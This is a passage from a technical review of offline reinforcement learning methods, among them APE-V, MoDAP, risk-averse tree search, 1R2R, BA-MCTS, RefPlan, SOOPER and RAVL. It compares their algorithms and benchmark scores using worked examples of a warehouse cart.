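A static policy could also benefit from 200 models. Chen, Luo and colleagues compared MAPLE-200 with MOPO, which trains a static policy, in environments altered after training by raising or lowering the robot's density, gravity or friction by half. MAPLE-200 averaged 47.8 over six such tests, compared with 18.6 for MOPO with 200 models and 27.4 for ordinary MOPO. Most of that lead came from Walker2d, where MAPLE-200 scored about 80 and MOPO with 200 models scored zero. On the four tests with other robots, MAPLE-200 averaged 31.3 and ordinary MOPO 26.5. The smaller MAPLE averaged 17.4 over all six tests, worse than ordinary MOPO, so memory did not help here without a large ensemble.

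### APE-V: a belief over value functions

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues avoid transition models because an accurate posterior over them is hard to obtain. Their algorithm, APE-V (adaptive policies with ensembles of value functions), instead uses several value functions, each representing one possible environment. A value function combines the information about transitions and rewards that matters for a given policy, and researchers in offline reinforcement learning already had working methods for training ensembles of value functions.

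The derivation begins with the relative belief:

b(h)(M) = P(M | h, D) / P(M | D)

Here h is the agent's history since the start of the episode and D is the dataset. The ratio measures how much more or less probable environment M has become during the episode. If the posterior probability of gripping brakes was 70% and a brake test raises it to 95%, the relative belief is 0.95/0.7 = 1.36 for gripping brakes and 0.05/0.3 = 0.17 for slipping ones.

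Proposition 5.2 shows how to change the policy's weights to raise its average return over the posterior:

∇J(π) = E_h [ ∇ E_a [ E_M [ b(h)(M) Q_M(h, a) ] ] ]

The symbol ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Histories h come from running the policy, which chooses actions a after h, and environments M are drawn from the original posterior. Q_M(h, a) is the policy's future return in M after action a. If the environment were known, the formula would contain a single value function instead of an average over possible environments. Multiplying by the relative belief gives more weight to environments that fit what the agent has seen in this episode.

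The value functions must also account for changes of mind. Proposition 5.3 gives each one its own Bellman equation:

Q_M(s, b, a) = E[ r + γ Q_M(s′, b′, a′) ]

The policy picks a′ using the updated belief b′, so Q_M includes the reward the agent can gain by changing course after it observes the result of a. The value function of a static policy does not include this reward. A side street that might be blocked would have a much lower value if the driver could not turn back after finding it blocked.

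APE-V keeps n value functions and a belief, which consists of n weights, one for each value function, that sum to 1. It repeatedly draws a recorded step and a random belief, updates that belief as if the agent had just observed the step, and trains every value function on its Bellman equation. It then trains the policy to choose actions with a high weighted average, b₁Q₁ + … + bₙQₙ. Training on random beliefs prepares the policy to act under any belief it is given later.

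Bayes' rule would need the probability of each observed step under each environment, which a value function does not supply. Ghosh and colleagues substitute a measure of surprise. For each value function they compute

δₖ = Qₖ(s, b, a) − ( r + γ E[ Qₖ(s′, b, a′) ] )

and update the belief by

new bₖ ∝ bₖ × exp(−δₖ²)

Suppose two value functions start with equal weights. The first one's estimate for an action is 1.8 too high, and the second one's is off by 0.1. Their weights are multiplied by exp(−3.24) = 0.039 and exp(−0.01) = 0.990, so after normalizing, the first value function's weight falls from 50% to about 4%. The agent makes these updates as it acts, while the network weights stay fixed.

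This substitute can mislead the agent. In a random environment, even a perfect value function makes errors at individual steps, because it predicts an average. The update also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the squared errors by 100, so a single step can be enough to make the agent almost certain.

APE-V also departs from the exact equation for Q_M by training every value function on the same recorded next states instead of next states from environment M. The value functions differ only in how they generalise from this data. None of them learns from simulated outcomes of untested actions, so APE-V has less opportunity than MAPLE to learn that such an action is worth trying for the information it would provide.

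### Locked doors and mazes

Ghosh and colleagues first tested APE-V in a room with four doors, one of them unlocked. The agent receives a photograph of a plane, car, ship or truck, and the category indicates which door is unlocked. It has 50 steps to leave the room. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and test episodes use pictures the agent has not seen. As in the clothing game, the agent observes everything it needs, but may misread it.

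APE-V had its highest success rate with an ensemble of five value functions. Ghosh and colleagues also tried applying the belief update only at test time, to an ensemble trained without regard to adaptation. This gave much of the improvement, but less than the full method. APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its five value functions identified the right door, because failures at other doors lowered the weights of the other four value functions. It also tended to try nearby doors before more probable ones further away, which saves steps when the agent can try several.

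The pessimistic agent, which subtracted the ensemble's spread from its average value, did worse than a single value function. It often stood still without trying any door. Suppose one value function gives 8 for going right and −8 for going up, and another gives the reverse. Each move has an average of 0 and a spread of 8, so its pessimistic value is −8. Staying put has a value of 0 in both, so the agent stays, even though this will never get it out of the room. Pessimism usually keeps an agent close to behaviour known to work, but here it made the agent prefer staying put only because the value functions all gave that action the same value.

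The second test used Procgen mazes. The offline data contained a step in every direction from every position in each training maze, so the only uncertainty came from new mazes. The table gives the share of new mazes that each agent solved.

| | 200 training mazes | 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Single value function | 24% | 75% |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 23% | 75% |
| APE-V | 31% | 79% |

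The advantage with 1,000 mazes is about as large as the variation between the four training runs, so the result for 200 mazes is stronger. The agent also has more to be uncertain about with 200 mazes. The ensemble had only two members, so the agent had little to choose between.

### APE-V's small effect on D4RL

On D4RL, Ghosh and colleagues built APE-V from SAC-N, a pessimistic method that trains N value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Each member of APE-V's ensemble is a SAC-N agent with a different N, ranging from 2 to a maximum of 10 for HalfCheetah, 20 for Walker2d and 500 for Hopper. A larger N makes the lowest estimate lower, so the members differ mainly in how pessimistic they are. During an episode, the belief therefore works more like a choice of how pessimistic to be than a choice between possible environments.

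On the five medium and medium-replay datasets with results for both methods, APE-V averaged 81.1 and SAC-N 80.0. Across all 11 datasets that Ghosh and colleagues reported, APE-V averaged 72.7 and SAC-N 73.3. On Walker2d medium, the APE-V policy scored higher when it could adapt its belief than when the researchers fixed that belief on any single ensemble member.

Ghosh and colleagues themselves call the improvement on D4RL relatively minor. They suggest that these datasets rarely leave an agent with several clearly different hypotheses. If they are right, D4RL is poorly suited to showing the benefits of adaptation.

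### MoDAP: training models to disagree

The number of models matters less if most of them pose the same problem. Suppose five models of a warehouse cart all predict that it will skid when braking from 4 m/s, and differ only slightly in the final speed they predict. The best policy in each is to drive slowly, so a policy that ignores its history does as well as one that identifies the model, and training doesn't teach the encoder to distinguish them. If the real cart's brakes do grip at that speed, the policy won't have learned to use them.

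In 2024, Choi, Zhao and colleagues, in *Diversification of Adaptive Policy for Effective Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to train the models themselves to differ. Their method, MoDAP, aims for models whose best trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, are different from one another. It measures this with mutual information, which is how much knowing the model M tells about the trajectory τ:

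I(τ; M) = E[ log ( p(τ | M) / p(τ) ) ]

p(τ | M) is the probability of the trajectory in model M, and p(τ) is its average probability over all the models. If every model makes the same predictions, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. With two equally weighted models, a trajectory that has probability 0.9 in its own model and 0.1 in the other contributes log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. The maximum average is log 2 = 0.69 for two models and log 5 = 1.61 for five, reached when a trajectory always gives away which model produced it.

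MoDAP trains a recurrent policy in much the same way as MAPLE, with one randomly chosen model per rollout but no uncertainty penalty. Between policy updates, it adjusts each model m to reduce

λ E[ log p(τ) − log p(τ | m) ] − E[ log P_m(s′ | s, a) ]

The first expectation is over rollouts in model m, and reducing it makes the models easier to tell apart. The second is over recorded steps and keeps each model's predictions close to the data. As a result, the models make similar predictions where there are plenty of records, but can differ where there are few. RAMBO also retrains its model during policy training, but always towards outcomes that are bad for the policy, whereas MoDAP's models can move towards good or bad outcomes.

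The loss rewards any difference in predictions, even one that doesn't affect the decision. For example, two models of the cart could score well by predicting different speeds for it in an empty aisle, where the best way to drive is the same in both. Choi and colleagues originally wanted to compare the trajectories of each model's own best policy, but computing a best policy for every model would take a lot of computation, so they use the single adaptive policy for all of them. The policy's action probabilities then appear in both p(τ | m) and p(τ) and cancel, which leaves only the models' transition probabilities.

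### What diversity achieved

The best-controlled test of MoDAP compares it with MAPLE, starting both from the same five models. Retraining raised the score by 54.3 on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data and by 39.6 on medium-replay. Choi and colleagues argue from these results that an ensemble's variety can matter more than its size.

Across the 12 D4RL datasets, MoDAP averaged 74.5 with five models, compared with 67.7 for RAMBO and 66.8 for MOPO. EDAC, a pessimistic method that trains 10 or 50 value functions to be diverse, had the highest average, 76.2. MAPLE's average of 50.1 in the same table comes from its original paper, which used an older version of the datasets, so the gap between MAPLE and MoDAP is unreliable. Results on Hopper were again mixed. MoDAP scored 106.6 on the medium data, the highest score in the table, but only 8.9 on the random data, where APE-V scored 31.3.

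Choi and colleagues also used nine NeoRL datasets, each in a version with 100 recorded trajectories and another with 1,000. This table gives the average scores:

| | 100 trajectories | 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 39.7 | 45.4 |
| MOPO | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| CQL | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| MoDAP | 45.1 | 57.1 |

MoDAP did far better than MOPO on these narrow datasets, which supports training without a penalty when the models are diverse. CQL scored higher than MoDAP with less data and about the same with more. MoDAP's worst failure was on the high-quality Hopper data with 100 trajectories, where it scored 20.2 with ten models, compared with 44.4 for behaviour cloning. With 40 models, MoDAP's score rose to 37.1.

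Retraining therefore reduces the number of models a policy needs, but a handful may still be too few. On the Walker2d medium data with 100 trajectories, five models gave poor results at every rollout length. Adding models made little difference when rollouts lasted only five steps, perhaps because the rollouts ended before the models' predictions diverged. The best results came from 20 or 40 models and rollouts of 40 steps. As with MAPLE, long rollouts helped only if the ensemble was large enough.

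### What retraining does to the posterior

The Bayesian objective averages over a posterior that the dataset and the prior fix in advance. MoDAP instead selects for models that are easy to tell apart, and the set of models it trains on changes after every update. A high average return over these models is therefore not an estimate of the expected return in the real environment.

The difference can change which policy is best. In the earlier cart example, when slipping brakes have a probability of 1%, the best policy skips the brake test and averages 9.7 points. Suppose retraining pushes one of five models towards slipping brakes. The cart then meets slipping brakes 20% of the time in training, where always driving fast averages 4 points and testing first averages 7.8. The trained policy will therefore test every time. Under the real posterior, where the probability is still 1%, it will average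 8.9 points, 0.8 less than the best policy.

A defender of MoDAP can reply that an ordinary ensemble is not a sample from the true posterior either. Its members' predictions outside the support of the data depend on random initial weights, and five equally weighted models cannot represent a probability of 1%. Losing an extra 0.8 points may be reasonable if it prepares the policy for a possibility that could lose it 20. But anyone who argues this way can no longer claim that the policy is approximately Bayes-optimal, and has to justify diversity as a precaution or by its results. Constant retraining also makes the encoder's task harder, because the models it has to recognise keep changing.

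Ni and colleagues note that MoDAP avoids explicit conservatism by adjusting its models during policy training. Their own method, NEUBAY, keeps its ensemble frozen. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) also freeze the ensemble in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, which studies robots whose joints are divided among several agents. They refine an ensemble on the dataset, freeze it, and then draw one model for each imagined trajectory. Each agent chooses its actions based on its own history of observations. The method scored highest in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset and second in the other four. Because these agents see only part of the robot's state, they would need memory even if they knew exactly how the robot worked. The results support training on a fixed set of sampled models, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes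 from working out which model is right.

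## Positions in between: cautious beliefs and planning at test time

Several methods fall between maximising the average return over the possible environments and training for the worst plausible one. They maintain a belief over environments but also give bad outcomes extra weight, add a penalty, or keep a cautious policy as a fallback.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a warehouse cart makes ten deliveries, with returns of −20, 2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10. The average is 4.8. With α = 0.2, only the worst two count, so CVaR is (−20 + 2)/2 = −9. With α = 0.25, half of the third-worst return counts as well, which gives (−20 + 2 + 2.5)/2.5 = −6.2. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst case.

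Equivalently, CVaR is the lowest average an adversary can reach by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. With α = 0.2, the adversary can raise each delivery's probability from 10% to at most 50%. It puts 50% on −20 and 50% on 2, so the average is again −9.

Caution of this kind does not always discourage probing. Take the earlier cart whose brakes slip with a probability of 1%, and which can test them for a penalty of 1 point:

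| Behaviour | α = 1 (average) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9.7 | 7.0 | −20 |
| Test, then choose a speed | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3 |
| Always slow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that cares only about the average drives fast without testing. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of slipping brakes to 10%, which makes the test worthwhile. With α = 0.01, the adversary can raise it to 100%. The agent would then learn nothing from the test, so it skips it and always drives slowly. More caution can therefore lead to more testing, but only up to a point.

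### A game against an adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the state includes the agent's belief. They turn the problem into a game with an extra number y, which starts at α and records how much power the adversary has left. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action.
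2. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor between 0 and 1/y, keeping the total at 1.
3. The game draws the next state from the altered probabilities and multiplies y by the factor for that state. The agent updates its belief.

With α = 0.1, the adversary can at first multiply a probability by at most 10. If it doubles the probability of a bad state and that state occurs, y rises to 0.2 and the maximum factor falls to 5. The limit of 1/α therefore applies to the product of the factors over a whole sequence of events. Rigter and colleagues prove that the agent's best strategy in this game maximises CVaR, and that the adversary can divide its power between making bad environments more probable and making bad luck more probable within each environment. The resulting policy guards against both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

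The algorithm, RA-BAMCP, solves the game approximately with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and focuses mostly on the promising ones. It runs 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can place up to six bets, without knowing its probability of winning. The table shows its final money over 2,000 games.

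| What the search maximises | Mean of worst 3% | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of all games | Seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 18 |
| CVaR with α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 | 79 |
| Average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 | 14 |

The most cautious agent hardly ever bet, so it avoided the unknown odds and learned nothing about them. It avoided betting because the prior gives the first bet a 1 in 11 chance of losing, and with α = 0.03 the adversary can multiply this by up to 33, enough to make a loss certain. With α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the chance only to about 45%, so betting remains attractive. The agent with α = 0.2 won somewhat less on average but did better in the worst fifth of games.

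In a second test, a car chose between types of road with unknown travel times. With α = 0.2, the cautious search had a mean return of 27.8 over the worst fifth of journeys, compared with 21.5 for the search that maximised the average, but its overall mean was 38.3 rather than 50.2. It also took about 205 seconds per journey, compared with 74 for the other search. Both test problems are much smaller than the D4RL robot tasks, and the algorithm has to recompute the posterior throughout its search tree, which rules out complex priors.

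### 1R2R: risk aversion without a changing belief

The same three researchers brought risk aversion to offline data. In the method of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, known as 1R2R, the posterior stays fixed and the policy is static. The method changes only how the model produces rollouts:

1. Start from a recorded state and let the policy choose an action.
2. Draw several candidate next states from the ensemble.
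3. Rank the candidates by their estimated value and keep only the worst fraction α.
4. Continue the rollout from one of those, and train the policy on the result.

If the models disagree about an action, some of the candidates will probably be poor, and the policy learns from those. The same happens if the models agree that the outcome is highly random. Rigter and colleagues derive the effect for bell-shaped predictions, when the value changes by K for each unit of change in the next state:

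CVaR = V(μ) − c |K| √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

Here V(μ) is the value of the average predicted state, σ_E is the disagreement between the models' means, and σ_A is the randomness each model predicts. The number c depends only on α and is about 1.75 for α = 0.1. In the cart example, braking from 4 m/s has a disagreement of 0.98 m/s and a predicted spread of 0.6 m/s. If each extra 1 m/s lowers the value by one point, the penalty for this action is 2.0 points. Braking from 1 m/s has a disagreement of 0.008 m/s and a predicted spread of 0.1 m/s, so its penalty is 0.18 points.

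The formula treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike, although an agent could remove only one of them by observing more. A static policy cannot remove either, so 1R2R avoids uncertain actions instead of trying them to learn more. It can also be very cautious, because it focuses on the worst fraction of outcomes at every step. With α = 0.1, a five-step rollout combines five outcomes from the worst tenth, which would happen by chance only once in 100,000 rollouts. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of excessive caution, but they prefer stepwise caution because it keeps the policy near the data at each step and works with short rollouts.

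The table shows normalised returns from tests of 1R2R on two problems with random outcomes: exchanging currency at a fluctuating rate and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients.

| | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with one model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without the bias towards bad outcomes | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
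| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, caution doubled the return in the worst tenth of runs and cut the average by about a fifth. A single model did almost as well as the ensemble, so most of the effect came from aversion to exchange-rate fluctuations rather than to uncertainty caused by missing data. In the HIV task, caution improved both measures, but RAMBO achieved nearly the same results by training against an adversarial model.

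On the standard D4RL robots, removing the bias towards bad outcomes made the value estimates diverge on several datasets, which supports the claim that risk aversion can replace a separate penalty. Results were mixed when the researchers added random pushes to Hopper and Walker2d. Averaged over the two robots and two push strengths, 1R2R's return in the worst tenth of runs was higher than CQL's on medium-replay data (42.9 against 31.5) but lower on medium-expert data (36.6 against 58.9).

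Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite 1R2R when they argue that an adaptive policy can stay risk-averse while it revises its decisions. The 2021 tree search is a better example, because 1R2R's policy does not use what it observed earlier in an episode.

### Tree search with a belief and a penalty

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) combines a changing belief with a penalty. Its method, BA-MCTS, starts by giving every model in an ensemble the same probability, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that predicted the observed transitions well.

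Suppose the three cart models predict speeds of 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 m/s after fast braking, each with a spread of 0.6, and the cart slows to 3.0 m/s. The models' probabilities change from a third each to about 0.1%, 21% and 79%.

BA-MCTS runs its search only during training. One decision goes as follows:

1. Take a state from the dataset and update the belief on the recorded steps that led to it.
2. Simulate 50 futures from that state. At each point, the search either tries a new action proposed by the current policy or returns to one that has looked promising.
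3. Draw each next state from the models in proportion to their probabilities, update the belief again, and subtract a penalty from the reward. As in MOBILE, the penalty is proportional to the spread of the models' value estimates.
4. At the end of each simulated future, add the learned value of the final state.
5. Choose an action with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it, and use the result to train the policy.

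To save time, the researchers search at only a tenth of the states and let the policy choose directly at the rest. The finished policy uses the agent's history but needs no search when in use.

The method both seeks information and avoids uncertain outcomes. Because the belief changes within each simulated future, the search can value an action for the information it provides. The penalty works against this, and it weights every model equally regardless of the belief. In the example, the model that predicts 0.8 m/s still adds to the penalty for fast braking after its probability has fallen to 0.1%.

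BA-MCTS averaged 80.3 over the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 76.5 for MOBILE when Chen and colleagues ran it themselves. But MOBILE averaged 80.0 in the scores that the VIPO paper collected, which leaves almost no lead. A comparison within one codebase gives better evidence about each part of the method:

| | Average score with a penalty | Average score without it | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
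| No belief, no search | 65.2 | | |
| Belief only | 71.1 | 55.4 | 4 hours |
| Belief and search | 74.5 | 60.6 | 41 hours |

The belief added about 6 points, and the search added another 3 but made training take ten times as long. Removing the penalty lowered the score by about 14 to 16 points, far more than either addition had raised it, so this system still needed pessimism even with a belief. But the effect varied between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, the full method scored 104.4 without the penalty and 96.7 with it.

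Chen and colleagues also trained policies to control a tokamak, a device that confines plasma for nuclear fusion. They used a learned simulator of a real machine in San Diego, in which the same action can have many results. The policies had to keep temperature, rotation and a pressure ratio close to target values, and perfect tracking would give a return of 0. The average return was −20.6 for the full method, −28.0 for the belief alone, −60.5 for CQL and −71.0 for the version with neither belief nor search. Some of these scores varied by about ten points between training runs, so the benefit of the belief is clearer than the benefit of the search.

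### Reflect-then-Plan: planning while the agent acts

A trained policy may respond poorly to a situation it rarely met in training. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a planner that works during deployment. The method, RefPlan, can improve any policy trained offline. Like VariBAD, it uses an encoder to infer a belief over m, a short list of numbers that represents the environment, but it keeps the decoder after training and uses it as the transition model.

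Each decision has five steps:

1. The encoder reads the episode so far and outputs a belief.
2. The planner draws between 1 and 16 samples of m from the belief.
3. The existing policy proposes many sequences of two or four actions.
4. The model simulates every sequence under every sample of m. The planner adds up the rewards and the learned value of the final state, and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between models.
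5. For each m, the planner averages the proposed actions, with weights that grow exponentially with their predicted returns. It then averages the results over the samples of m, and the agent takes the first action of the combined plan.

The agent then observes what happened and repeats the process. It adapts because new observations change the belief, but it has little reason to try actions just to learn from them. The simulations hold each m fixed, so a plan scores no higher for the information it would reveal.

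In the earlier cart example, suppose the brakes are equally likely to grip or slip and each plan covers a whole delivery. Driving fast is the best plan if they grip, and driving slowly is the best if they slip. Testing the brakes is second best in both cases but has the highest average return. With a typical setting, RefPlan would still give the test only about 27% of the weight and each of the other plans about 37%. It would then average the actions themselves, and the average of two good actions can be a bad one, such as driving straight at a shelf when the cart could pass it on either side. Jeong and colleagues note that a different way of sampling plans may work better when there are several distinct good options.

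The clearest benefits appeared in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained policies on medium-expert data and started them from states in the random data. On Walker2d, the scores were:

| Original policy | On its own | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 65.0 | 86.0 | 92.6 |
| MAPLE | 66.8 | 74.1 | 87.8 |
| COMBO | 62.5 | 66.9 | 72.8 |

LOOP is an earlier planner that penalises disagreement but has no belief. COMBO is another pessimistic method. MAPLE's policy is already adaptive, so its improvement suggests that planning can help even a policy with a learned memory. But on Hopper, LOOP did slightly better than RefPlan with two of the three policies.

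Across five kinds of policy and 15 datasets, RefPlan improved scores by 11.6% on average and LOOP by 5.3%. To check whether RefPlan did better only because it simulates more, Jeong and colleagues gave LOOP 16 times as many samples. RefPlan still scored higher in all six tests, but by 0.3 points or less on Hopper. Two other details weaken the case that the belief helps. The researchers chose the best of 240 combinations of settings for RefPlan but of only 60 for LOOP. In 16 of the 75 pairings of policy and dataset, RefPlan's best setting drew only one sample of m, so it did not average over possible environments.

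The planner is fast enough for many robots. With four-step plans and four samples of m, it made about 53 decisions a second on one graphics card. Training the encoder and model took at most about five hours, not counting the original policy's training.

### Setting the degree of caution at test time

Most pessimistic methods set the level of caution during training, so someone who finds a 1R2R policy too cautious has to train another with a larger α. Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that adaptive policies can remain moderately conservative and that this conservatism can even be adjustable at test time, citing *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023).

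Planners can offer this control with almost no extra work. In RA-BAMCP, α is the starting value of y, so a user could choose a different α for each journey. RefPlan applies its penalty for disagreement only while planning, although the policy that proposes its actions keeps whatever caution it learned. A policy without a planner can offer the same choice if it takes the degree of caution as an input and is trained on a range of values.

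The user still has to work out which value of an adjustable setting is right, and small changes can have large effects. In the first cart table, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the best behaviour from testing the brakes to never finding out whether they work. But a user who can watch the results may correct a poor choice without retraining, which helps when the right value is hard to choose from the data.

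### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Ni, Jain and colleagues also accept that some conservatism may be necessary, citing *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). That paper is about an agent that keeps collecting data and retraining after deployment. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained on offline data or in a simulator, and uses it as a fallback while another policy explores.

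Safety here means keeping the expected total of some cost, such as damage, below a budget d. At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d

Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the cautious policy. It adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

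Suppose the budget is 10, the cart has already incurred a cost of 4, and a proposed action has a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 5. Ignoring discounting, the total is 12, so the cautious policy takes over. More data from permitted actions might lower the penalty to 2. The total would then be 9, and the cart could try the action.

SOOPER uses optimism to decide where to explore and pessimism to decide when to stop. Its exploring policy trains in the learned model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain places. A rollout ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of the return that policy would get from there. The exploring policy therefore learns to stay within the budget whenever doing so gives a higher return.

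Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets the safety constraint in every episode of learning. They also prove a bound on the total reward it loses while learning, compared with the best safe policy. SOOPER was safer and collected more reward than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and they tested it on real hardware too. These results support keeping a cautious policy available during exploration, but not penalising every uncertain action in the final policy.

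The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in every plausible model and that the model's stated range of error contains the truth. It bounds only the expected cost, so an individual run can still go badly. If the model is wrong about the brakes at 4 m/s and predicts a low cost with little uncertainty, the check will let the cart go ahead.

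## Whether the penalty can be dropped: overestimated values and long rollouts

Pessimistic methods penalise uncertain actions because a learned model may be wrong about them. But a policy trained in a model can also fail because its value estimates are too high, even where the model is right. If overestimation is the main problem, a penalty may work largely by accident, and another way of reducing overestimation might leave the policy free to try uncertain actions. The early experiments fit both explanations. MOPO's average score fell from 36.7 to 23.5 without its penalty, which could be because the policy exploited the model's mistakes or because its value estimates became far too high.

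### Failure in a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two explanations by removing model error. They took MOBILE, which penalises disagreement about the value of the next state, and replaced its learned model with the true simulator, leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty became zero, as MOPO's and MOReL's would have.

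Scores fell, although they should have risen if model error were the only problem. The average over three Walker2d datasets fell from 97.6 to 7.6, and the Hopper average fell from 107.7 to 31.6. HalfCheetah fell less, from 84.8 to 76.4.

The cause was the length of the rollouts. Most model-based methods stop a rollout after a few steps to limit compounding error, and Sims and colleagues kept that limit even with the true simulator, which has no errors to compound. They call states that can be reached only on the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy, edge-of-reach states.

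Suppose a warehouse cart's logs contain speeds up to 2 m/s, the cart can gain at most 0.5 m/s per step, and each rollout starts from a logged state and lasts three steps. The cart can then reach 3.2 m/s only on the third step, when the rollout ends. Training updates the value of the state where a step starts, using the estimated value of the state where it ends. The estimate for 3.2 m/s therefore affects the values of slower speeds, but no step starts at 3.2 m/s to correct it. If that estimate is too high, the policy learns to accelerate towards 3.2 m/s, and more rollouts of the same length won't correct the error.

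Offline agents have the same problem with untested actions. A model predicts the outcomes of actions missing from the dataset, but the states where its rollouts end remain untested.

A small experiment supports this explanation. An agent moved a point around a plane in episodes of 30 steps, but its training rollouts lasted only 10. Returns rose at first, then collapsed even though the model was perfect, as the policy began to head for states whose values training had never corrected. By the end, it aimed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, about 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

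Training in a learned model without a penalty produced value estimates above 10¹⁰ on the Walker2d medium-expert data. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size, so the model would have had to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify such values. Its predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards, so errors in reward prediction cannot explain the large value estimates.

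### Pessimism about values instead of models

Penalties on model uncertainty worked because the models' predictions differ most far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing that disagreement lowers the values of those states too. On three datasets, Sims and colleagues found only a loose correlation (0.27 to 0.49) between MOPO's penalty and an estimate of uncertainty about values.

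Their own method, RAVL, addresses the values directly. It trains N value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in every update:

Q_n(s, a) ← r + γ min over i of Q_i(s′, a′)

The value functions disagree most about states whose values training never updates, so taking their minimum lowers the estimates there. With the true simulator, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets and MOBILE averaged 38.5. With learned models, RAVL averaged 93.8 and MOBILE 96.7.

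These results show that a method can work on the D4RL robots without a penalty on model uncertainty. RAVL is still pessimistic, since it uses the lowest of ten value estimates, so the results don't show that pessimism is unnecessary. Sims and colleagues also point out that learned models of these robots are very accurate, and that model error is a separate problem which may matter more elsewhere. In their tests with camera images, RAVL did better when they kept a penalty for model disagreement.

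### Why longer rollouts reduce overestimation

A longer rollout offers a cure that involves no pessimism about values. If the agent imagines H steps before it relies on a learned value, its target for the first action is

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H + γᴴ Q(end of rollout)

The rewards come from the model. Only the last term comes from the learned value function, and its weight shrinks as H grows:

| Rollout length H | Weight of the final value, 0.99ᴴ |
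|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 |
| 20 | 0.818 |
| 64 | 0.526 |
| 256 | 0.076 |

If the value estimate at the end of a rollout is 100 points too high, discounting reduces that error at the start to 95 points for a five-step rollout and to fewer than 8 for a 256-step rollout. Ni and colleagues extend an error bound by Sims and colleagues to policies with memory. In their version, the error at the start is at most γᴴ times the error at the end, plus the discounted errors from fitting each step in between, where γ is the discount factor and H is the rollout length.

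The difference grows when training repeats the update many times. Suppose the value estimate at the end of a rollout is always 10% too high relative to current estimates elsewhere. With H = 5, each round multiplies the old estimate by 1.1 × 0.951 = 1.046 before adding the new rewards, so the estimates grow without limit. With H = 256, the multiplier is 0.084, and the estimates settle less than 1% above the true values.

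In long rollouts, the model's predicted rewards make up most of the target. Longer rollouts therefore help the agent only while the model's errors stay small, which is why most researchers had kept them short.

Long rollouts can also be combined with a penalty. MOReL, from 2020, used rollouts of up to 500 steps. Its HALT state has a known, very low value, so that value can't be overestimated once a rollout enters the state. Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 method that runs imagined episodes to their full 1,000 steps and still penalises uncertainty. With a light penalty, ADM-v2's longest rollouts could make results worse. Longer rollouts therefore don't guarantee that the penalty becomes unnecessary.

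### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, aims to maximise the average return over an ensemble without any penalty. This idea is easiest to apply in the slot-machine experiment described earlier. If the untested arm is equally likely to have any payout rate, an agent that knew the rate would average 62.5 payouts in 100 pulls, compared with 50 for an agent that always pulls the familiar arm. Every imagined episode ran for all 100 pulls, so no rollout was cut short and values could not be overestimated at a cutoff.

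Ni and colleagues also use a specially constructed pair of slot machines to prove that a Bayes-optimal policy can beat a worst-case policy by a definite margin. Like the hidden-exit example, this shows that such problems exist but not how common they are.

For robots, training goes as follows:

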